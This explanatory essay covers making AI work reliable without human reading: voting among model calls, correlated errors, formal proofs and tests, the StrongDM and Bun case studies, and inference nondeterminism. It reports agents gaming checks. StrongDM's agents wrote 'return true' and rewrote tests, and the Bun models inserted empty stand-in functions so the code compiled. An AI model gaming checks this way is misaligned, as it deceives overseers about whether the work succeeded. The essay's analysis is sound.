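Voting is the best reply to the argument that small error rates multiply. If the lead an answer needs to win stays fixed, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the task, but the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the length. At 99% accuracy per step, raising the lead by one vote is enough for a task about 99 times as long. The average number of votes per step is roughly k/(2p − 1), where k is the lead and p is the accuracy, which gives 4.1 votes for a lead of four. One pass through the puzzle without voting takes about a million calls and almost certainly fails, while voting with a lead of four takes about 4.3 million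 calls and almost certainly succeeds.

The saving depends on making each call very small. If a call had to produce m moves, two votes would match only if all m moves matched, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would rise by a factor of about $1/p^{m-1}$. At 99% accuracy per move ($p = 0.99$), that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and more than 20,000 for 1,000.

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of moves and projected the cost of the full puzzle. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, was projected to cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models, although o3-mini made fewer errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token. On answers of normal length, gpt-4.1-mini made about one error in a thousand. The researchers used a lead of three, the minimum for a 95% chance of finishing at that error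 rate. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, with at least three answers per move and more than 3.1 million model calls in total.

Before counting votes, the software also threw out answers as suspect if they were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one rejected answer, the model mistakenly concluded that three moves were legal when, according to its instructions, there would be only one, and it kept going over the same problem until it reached its token limit.

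Discarding these answers barely lowered the average error rate, because there were so few of them. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, there should be about one such move in the entire puzzle. When the researchers instead accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting, they found many more.

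Most moves needed only three votes and a few needed more than five. The hardest, step 10,241, took 18. In the sample answers from that step, the model sometimes misread the position, which lists each peg's disks from bottom to top. It read one list from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. In one version it wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and in another at the end. Votes had to match on both the move and the new position, so the same misreading counted as two different wrong answers. If they had counted as one, the vote would have been closer. The researchers drew extra samples afterwards and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing.

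One completed run can't show that the system would succeed 95% of the time. The better evidence is that the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicts. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether models can carry out very long procedures, and the puzzle lets them check every move.

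### What step-by-step voting requires

MAKER's prompt included a strategy that made every move almost mechanical, and Meyerson and colleagues accept that coming up with a plan is a different problem from carrying one out. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model work out the plan as well. It proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, and the system used votes to choose the split, the answers to the pieces and the way to recombine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication splits neatly into smaller problems, and handling refunds under written rules may too, but most of the work of fixing an unexplained bug is finding the right steps.

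The software also has to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for a Hanoi move, which is three numbers, and nearly as easy for a refund instruction, which is an order number, an item and a payment method. But two good emails to a customer will hardly ever match word for word, so voting on them requires another program or model to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that judgment can be wrong.

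Voting also has to happen before the action, so the software has to compare drafts of a refund instruction, not payments.

The hardest requirement is that the right answer must be the most common one on every step, because high average accuracy is not enough. If a single step has an accuracy of 40% and its wrong votes all agree, a required lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning that step, and a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. The whole task can't succeed more often than that step, even if every other step is flawless.

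### When the model is consistently wrong about a step

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other on a row of 2n + 1 squares and must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, Pushkin and Abbé put the strategy in the prompt and made a separate call for each move.

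On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces per side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, it usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, leaving out one piece from a long row of identical red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. Voting didn't help on these moves because the same mistake kept recurring.

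The LEAD method makes the steps less isolated. The software first collects several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all match. Otherwise, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts moves it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and the software continues until one answer leads by three votes.

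This works because a move that is hard at the start of an answer may be easy in the middle of one. With 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its answer started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and in every sample when it started two moves earlier.

| o4-mini on Checkers Jumping | 11 per side | 12 per side | 13 per side | Tokens per attempt, 13 per side |
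|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
| With voting, lead of three | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

Pushkin and Abbé removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With 13 pieces per side, success fell from 76% to 28% when the model didn't look ahead, and to zero when the software used only sequences from the current position. The method uses a lot of tokens, about 36,000 per move, for a puzzle that a short program can solve. A change of notation might use fewer. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical letters, but they did not test this.

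LEAD can also fail, because it accepts a move without further work when all the first answers agree. With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2's first answers agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the first round from 17 votes to 70. That brought the success rate to 80% but used 43.5 million tokens per attempt.

The hard moves largely differed between models, which suggests that mixing models in one vote would help, as long as the models don't share errors.

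### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input is tiny.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once on two of those. According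 to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some of its advocates attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated what it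 had done. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points, and this error appeared across different agents and all three programming languages.

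Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 across all the trios that Ron and colleagues could form. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a trio could outvote. Voting removed almost none of the mistakes that programs shared. About 32% of trios failed at least once, and those trios failed about 416 times on average, close to the count for a typical faulty program. If the programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed less than once per million inputs.

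### Models that agree on wrong answers

Language models share errors on ordinary questions too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer. The models are more than a year old, but if greater accuracy makes models share more errors, voting among newer models may help less.

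Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such agreement costs. If k voters have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The reference answers were majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so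 some of the "errors" are debatable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, has clearer right answers and a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A panel of unequal models may score lower than its best member because weaker members outvote it, but a company has to test the models on questions with known answers before it can tell which one is best.

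*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit that no number of voters can overcome. In its model, whether a voter is right depends partly on a factor common to all voters, such as how misleading the question is, and partly on that voter's own luck. A large vote averages out the luck but not the common factor. If each voter has accuracy α, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common factor, then the error rate of an unlimited vote is

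$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 99% accuracy and ρ = 0.4, this is about 1 in 8,500. That would be excellent for a single decision, but it would mean more than 100 errors in a million-step task.

These results are consistent with the million-step experiment. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random Hanoi moves, and it got no move wrong both times. Errors can be close to independent on mechanical steps, but they are much less independent when a question is misleading or a rule is ambiguous. In those cases, more votes from the same model or similar ones add little. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between votes so that the model doesn't start from the same misleading text every time.

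A company can also use repetition to detect errors without taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that compared the outputs of two separately written programs and disconnected if they differed by too much, so that the aircraft would land using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A refund desk could pay only when several of a model's attempts agree and pass the other cases to an employee. This would catch a miscopied order number, because the model is unlikely to make the same copying mistake twice. But if the model misreads a new returns rule the same way every time, the attempts will agree and the desk will pay without an employee checking.

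## The case for automatic checking in place of human reading

A short conventional program could catch the misreading of the returns rule that gets past a vote. It would take the price from the order record, apply the rule as the shop's staff had coded it, and block any refund that didn't match. Even if the agent kept repeating the mistake, no wrong refund would get through, because the program compares each amount with the rule rather than with the agent's other answers.

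The third position on unattended use extends this to model output in general, holding that nobody needs to read the work if a dependable automatic check tests it. Supporters add that human readers couldn't keep up anyway. The software researcher Martin Monperrus, who co-wrote two of the studies described earlier, offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker."

The economics are simple if the check makes no mistakes. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, costs g to produce and costs v to check, and that the software keeps trying until the check accepts. It needs 1/p attempts on average, so an accepted result costs

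$$\frac{g+v}{p}$$

If an attempt costs 10 cents and is right one time in five, and each automatic check costs 1 cent, a correct result costs 55 cents on average. If a person does each check for 5 dollars instead, a correct result costs 25.50 dollars, nearly all of it for reading. A model that is usually wrong can therefore be useful where checking is cheap. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) makes the same point with the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. This calculation of costs ignores the mistakes that real checks make.

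### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. However, a layperson can only see faults that show on the screen, and couldn't tell whether the site was leaking private messages.

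For other tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets people check code without reading it. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests only once, and can then use them on any number of solutions. Coding the returns rule is the same kind of preparation.

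His *verifier's law* holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes only seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The law is about training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the ones that pass, so a fast, accurate check gives the model a lot to learn from. As evidence, Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so their success is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to score. An easy check is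 also not enough for training. Factoring is easy to check, but it fails the fifth condition because a wrong pair of factors gives no hint of how close it was, and no amount of practice is known to help.

A company that only wants to accept or reject finished work needs the first four conditions but not the fifth. A refund amount meets all four. An email apologising to the customer fails the first, because two managers may disagree about whether it is good.

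### When checking is harder

Checking is not always easier than producing. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. Similarly, multiplying two primes is easy, but there is no known quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

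Recipients can reject outputs that are hard to check. A buyer can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop, and can require that a product of two primes come with the primes themselves. The producer then has to supply evidence that makes the check easy. Many websites refuse raw HTML, in which harmful code is difficult to rule out, and give users a simpler markup instead. Similarly, a refund desk could make its agent fill in a form with an order number, an item and a payment method instead of letting it write its own database commands.

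Automatic checking works less well when the claim is that nothing is wrong. Someone who says that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. There is no equally short way to prove that a program has no holes, because the claim covers every possible input. An attacker, or a model whose training rewarded it for getting work accepted, could hide a single flaw anywhere, so the checker has to search everywhere. Other models can help to search, and people can easily confirm the specific flaws they report. But when the models stop reporting flaws, it is hard to tell whether none remain or the models are missing them.

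Mathematical proof avoids this difficulty. A proof is a finite text that settles a claim about infinitely many cases, and a computer can check it line by line.

### What each kind of check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A mathematician or a model states a theorem in it and writes out the argument in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in every case it covers, no matter how unreliable the author was. This assumes that the kernel has no bug and that the proof contains no unproved assumptions, which Lean lets authors mark with "sorry". In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues therefore offer formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in mathematics.

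Even a perfect proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose that the shop wants a proof that its refund program never pays back more than the customer paid. An engineer writes this in Lean as the claim that, for every order,

$$\text{paid}-\text{refunded}\ \ge\ 0$$

and declares both amounts to be natural numbers, that is, whole cents from zero upwards. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 20 − 200 is 0. The claim is therefore true of every possible refund program, including one that pays ten times the price, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. The engineer should have written that refunded ≤ paid. In ordinary arithmetic the two are equivalent, which is why a reader could easily miss the mistake. And even the corrected statement holds for a program that never pays anybody anything. A model could translate the shop's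 English into Lean, but then somebody has to check the translation.

Compilers and type checkers prove much less about a program, but they do it automatically. A compiler turns source code into something a machine can run, and a type checker makes sure that each operation receives the right kind of data. When they accept a program, they rule out certain errors in every run. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it, but it can't check whether the program does the right job. A function that returns a refund in cents to a bank that expects dollars may pass, because both are numbers.

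If a trusted program already does the same job, engineers can run it and the new program on the same inputs and compare the results. This comparison covers only the inputs they try, and it treats any bug in the trusted program as correct behavior.

A test suite is a list of inputs with the results a program should give. Passing it shows that the program handles those cases as the tests' author expected. The author has to think of each case and work out the answer, whereas engineers with a reference program can generate as many cases as they like. If nobody thought of an order that arrives in two deliveries, the suite doesn't test how the program handles one.

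Simulated environments test a model's actions instead of its answers. *τ-bench*, for example, uses a shop database and simulated customers. A pass means the agent brought the simulation to the right final state, but real customers and services may not behave like the simulated ones.

Finally, a second language model can read and judge almost any output, including the apology email, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the output is good. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will soon carry a checklist on which Claude, Gemini and GPT each confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. Three ticks would be some evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent opinions, because models often make the same errors, as Kohli's judges did.

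### StrongDM: no human writes or reads the code

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a radical attempt to put this view into practice. McCarthy is co-founder and chief technology officer of StrongDM, whose software controls access to businesses' systems. In July 2025 he and two colleagues set up a team whose rules now forbid people to write or review code. People provide specifications and examples of use, and agents write, test and revise the program until the results are good enough.

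The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Some agents passed narrow tests without doing the job by writing "return true", which reports success whatever the input. Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team replaced the tests with *scenarios*, which describe how someone would use the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code, where the agents couldn't see them. Machine-learning researchers hold back some of their data from training for the same reason.

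Many of StrongDM's programs contain language models, so the same scenario can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The team therefore replaced a simple pass or fail with *satisfaction*, the fraction of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, as judged by a language model. This is an average, like pass@1, and has the same weakness. If one scenario in a hundred always gives the wrong person access, satisfaction can still be 99%, which would be a bad result for security software.

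The scenarios run against what McCarthy calls the Digital Twin Universe, a set of working copies of outside services such as Slack, Jira, Google Docs and the login service Okta. On the copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without fees or usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. Agents built the copies too. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team gave the agents each service's public documentation and had them imitate the service. The target was for each copy to work with the client libraries that programmers already use to connect to the real service. If the libraries work just as well with the copy, it is faithful in the respects that those libraries exercise.

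Simon Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. He finds the hidden scenarios a fascinating answer and compares them to aggressive testing by an outside team. McCarthy thinks a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use, or about $20,000 a month, but Willison says the method interests him far less at that price.

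Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the builder and the judge are the same kind of system. A human tester is useful largely because the tester's assumptions differ from the programmer's. If a model wrote the code and a similar model judges it, both may miss the same problem. More test scenarios won't necessarily help, because hiding them from the builder doesn't change what the judge tends to miss.

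Stanford Law School also asks who is liable if an access system fails because of an error no person saw: the three engineers, the company that sold the product, or the company whose model wrote the code. A customer who asks how the software was made could get a truthful answer but be unable to assess it, because no standard sets a minimum satisfaction score. The usual contracts disclaim liability in the same words used when engineers read every line. A vendor that trusted its checks could offer a warranty based on them, but according to Stanford, none has.

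The claim that this works comes from McCarthy himself. Willison visited by invitation in October 2025 and saw the agents, the copied services and the simulated users in operation, so an outsider has confirmed that the system runs. Neither he nor McCarthy gives a defect rate, a satisfaction score or a comparison with human-reviewed code. StrongDM has published some software that outsiders can inspect, including a store for agents' conversation histories that has more than 30,000 lines of code.

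### Bun: a million lines and an existing test suite

The port of Bun is a better test of the idea, because the checks existed before the models started work and anyone can look at the result. Bun is a widely used open-source program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this caused crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all of it into Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

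Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. On one platform, they made about 1.39 million checks. The Zig code also served as a reference, and Sumner kept the translation as literal as he could so that reviewers could compare the two versions file by file.

Sumner first worked out a translation guide with Claude and tried the process on three files. Then up to 64 copies of the model ran at the same time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

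None of the code ran at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and the models worked through them as a list. When Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the models stopped writing stand-ins. The models then worked on the tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. After 11 days, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted. At list prices, the model use cost about 165,000 dollars.

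The checks caught different faults. In one file, a reviewing model found that the new code handed a data channel to an outside library to close later, then immediately released the channel's memory. The library would have kept using that memory and released it a second time. Rust is supposed to prevent this, but the compiler accepted the code because its rules don't extend to the outside library. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its rules and an error can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses.

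By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The compiler, the reviewing models and more than a million checks had missed them. Sumner says all 19 have been fixed.

- Bun's development server relied on a line that both tested a condition and added a file to a list. Zig runs such lines in every build. The Rust equivalent disappears from the version that users receive, so the file never joined the list, and live reloading broke for some projects. Developers' own builds worked.
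- The models left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the limit, but evidently no test did.
- One command printed the name of the package "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

The test suite checked only the behavior that Bun's developers had thought to write tests for over five years. The port could pass every test and still differ from the old program elsewhere or repeat its bugs, and at least one old bug did carry over. The Zig version could write past the end of a list, and the Rust version stopped with an error at the same point.

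The first stable Rust version came out on August 20. According to Bun (2026), it added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace, but was still not fully compatible with it. Bun v1.4.1 fixed 202 issues. Bun v1.4.2 fixed two regressions, including one from v1.4.1 that stopped some programs from loading. On October 10, Sumner (2026) listed 166 more fixes in *Bun v1.4.3*. These totals don't measure the quality of the port, because they mix its errors with old bugs and faults in new features. The same is true of the 36 security issues that the developers patched in the week of the merge, according to the changelog *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026).

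Outsiders have confirmed part of Sumner's account. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on the port, found that the port behaved better than the last Zig version under the conditions that mattered for that service. But Prisma said that the unsafe code needed auditing and the translated code needed review. Sumner had written that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already used the port and that barely anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of the unreleased Bun.

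One dissatisfied user, Piirainen, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, shortly before the stable release, about missed dates, more than 5,000 open proposals for changes, and so much unsafe code that the promised memory safety was in doubt. He also quotes Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, who had been horrified by the "abuse of assertions" in Bun's old code. An assertion is a line that tests a condition, so the live-reloading fault came from this same habit, which did harm when it was translated literally into Rust.

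Sumner read some of the code, so the port doesn't quite show that human reading is unnecessary. He watched the models' output for most of the 11 days, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the Zig and Rust himself. But one person can't carefully read a million new lines in that time, so he relied mainly on the checks. The Ladybird browser project found the same conditions useful, and began its own AI-assisted move to Rust with parts of its JavaScript engine that were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests (Willison, 2026).

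### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: with and without formal proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

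Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. Readers have only the written argument for those without one, and OpenAI itself warned that some of those results could contain errors.

The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, in some cases to repair the argument. Techno-Science doesn't say whether any of these had a formalisation. But Lean would reject a step invalidated by a sign error, while a human reader can easily miss it in a long manuscript.

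OpenAI had taken a stricter approach two months earlier, when it published solutions to ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had Lean proofs without a single "sorry", so the kernel had checked every step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. It had needed to be more cautious in February about ten attempts at a research-level challenge, conceding in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

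The success of the October collection is so far OpenAI's own claim. The company consulted a panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to publish, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians have not confirmed the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI also kept its prompts private, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to disclose them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the panel called the release the start of a process because people still need time to understand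 the work.

The time a specialist needs to check a result depends heavily on whether it has a Lean proof. Anyone can run Lean on a published proof without trusting OpenAI or the model. A specialist then has to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure they state the real problem and not a trivial one, and judge whether the result is new and matters. The specialist can skip the proof itself, which is usually by far the longest part. For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, the specialist has to check every line, which can take months or years for major results.

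## Would removing the randomness make unattended use safe?

Lean's kernel returns the same result every time it checks a given proof, but a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Engineers now know how to make a model as repeatable as the kernel, though the model then runs more slowly. Repeatability does less to make unattended use safe than one might expect, because "randomness" can mean the random choice of tokens, the variation between runs, or the errors, and removing one doesn't necessarily remove the others.

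A model can choose tokens at random and still give the same answer every time. Software calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The example in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a guide to a program for running language models, uses a temperature of 0.7 with a seed of 42, and its output repeats exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how a similar program, SGLang, does this. For each possible token i, the software computes a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the seed, converts it into a noise term, and adds that to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total:

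$$\text{chosen token}=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}-\ln(-\ln u_i)\right)$$

Over many seeds, this method picks each token in proportion to its softmax probability. In the customer-service example, "refund", "replacement" and "discount" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the seed gives them 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 at a temperature of 1, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and the software picks "replacement". It will pick "replacement" every time anyone repeats the request with that seed, even if the customer is only entitled to a refund.

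Runs can also vary when nothing is chosen at random, as they do at temperature zero, and they can vary without any error.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Even at temperature zero, the scores from which the software picks the top token can change slightly from run to run, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

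$$(1000+4)+4=1000 \qquad\qquad 1000+(4+4)=1010$$

In the first sum, 1,000 plus 4 rounds down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. In the second, the two fours are added first to make 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits than this in most formats, but each score requires a huge number of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

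The order of addition changes because a server handles several users' requests together, in a batch whose size varies. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software divides one request's numbers among several cores and combines their subtotals at the end. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding in a customer's answer, even though their text is not used to compute it. The usual explanation was that the chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this does not explain the changing order when a model generates text. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gave identical results down to the last bit.

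A tiny change in rounding usually makes no difference, because the top token is much more likely than the next one. But if two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the answers diverge from there.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

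The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, the software can always split a list of 1,000 numbers into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, rather than into however many equal pieces will keep the cores busy. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang. In one LMSYS test, 50 trials produced as many as 18 different outputs before the change and only one afterwards.

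Rounding matters more when the chip keeps fewer digits. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model in this format at temperature zero. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the type and number of chips and the batch size. A model that reasons at length before it answers has many near-ties, and the way an early one is resolved can change the whole argument. The paper found that 32-bit arithmetic made the outputs almost perfectly repeatable, and it proposes storing the model in 16 bits to save memory while calculating in 32.

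Faster remedies may be incomplete. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports one that adds less than 4% to response times for small batches. It brings the outputs of different number formats closer but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Splitting a model across a different number of chips can also change the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes a method that prevents this by fixing the order within and between chips.

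Companies that run open models themselves can now turn on a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang. vLLM supports chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and lists tested models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and others, but its deterministic mode is still in beta and may slow the model down. Companies that rent a model over the internet depend on what the provider offers. Thinking Machines Lab wrote in 2025 that such services were not deterministic in practice, even at temperature zero.

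Setting the temperature to zero without these changes did not make the results more consistent for the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. In one set-up, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks over ten runs at its recommended temperature of 0.6, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at zero. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B on their own machines. They also found variation at temperature zero in Devstral 2, which they used through Mistral's hosted service.

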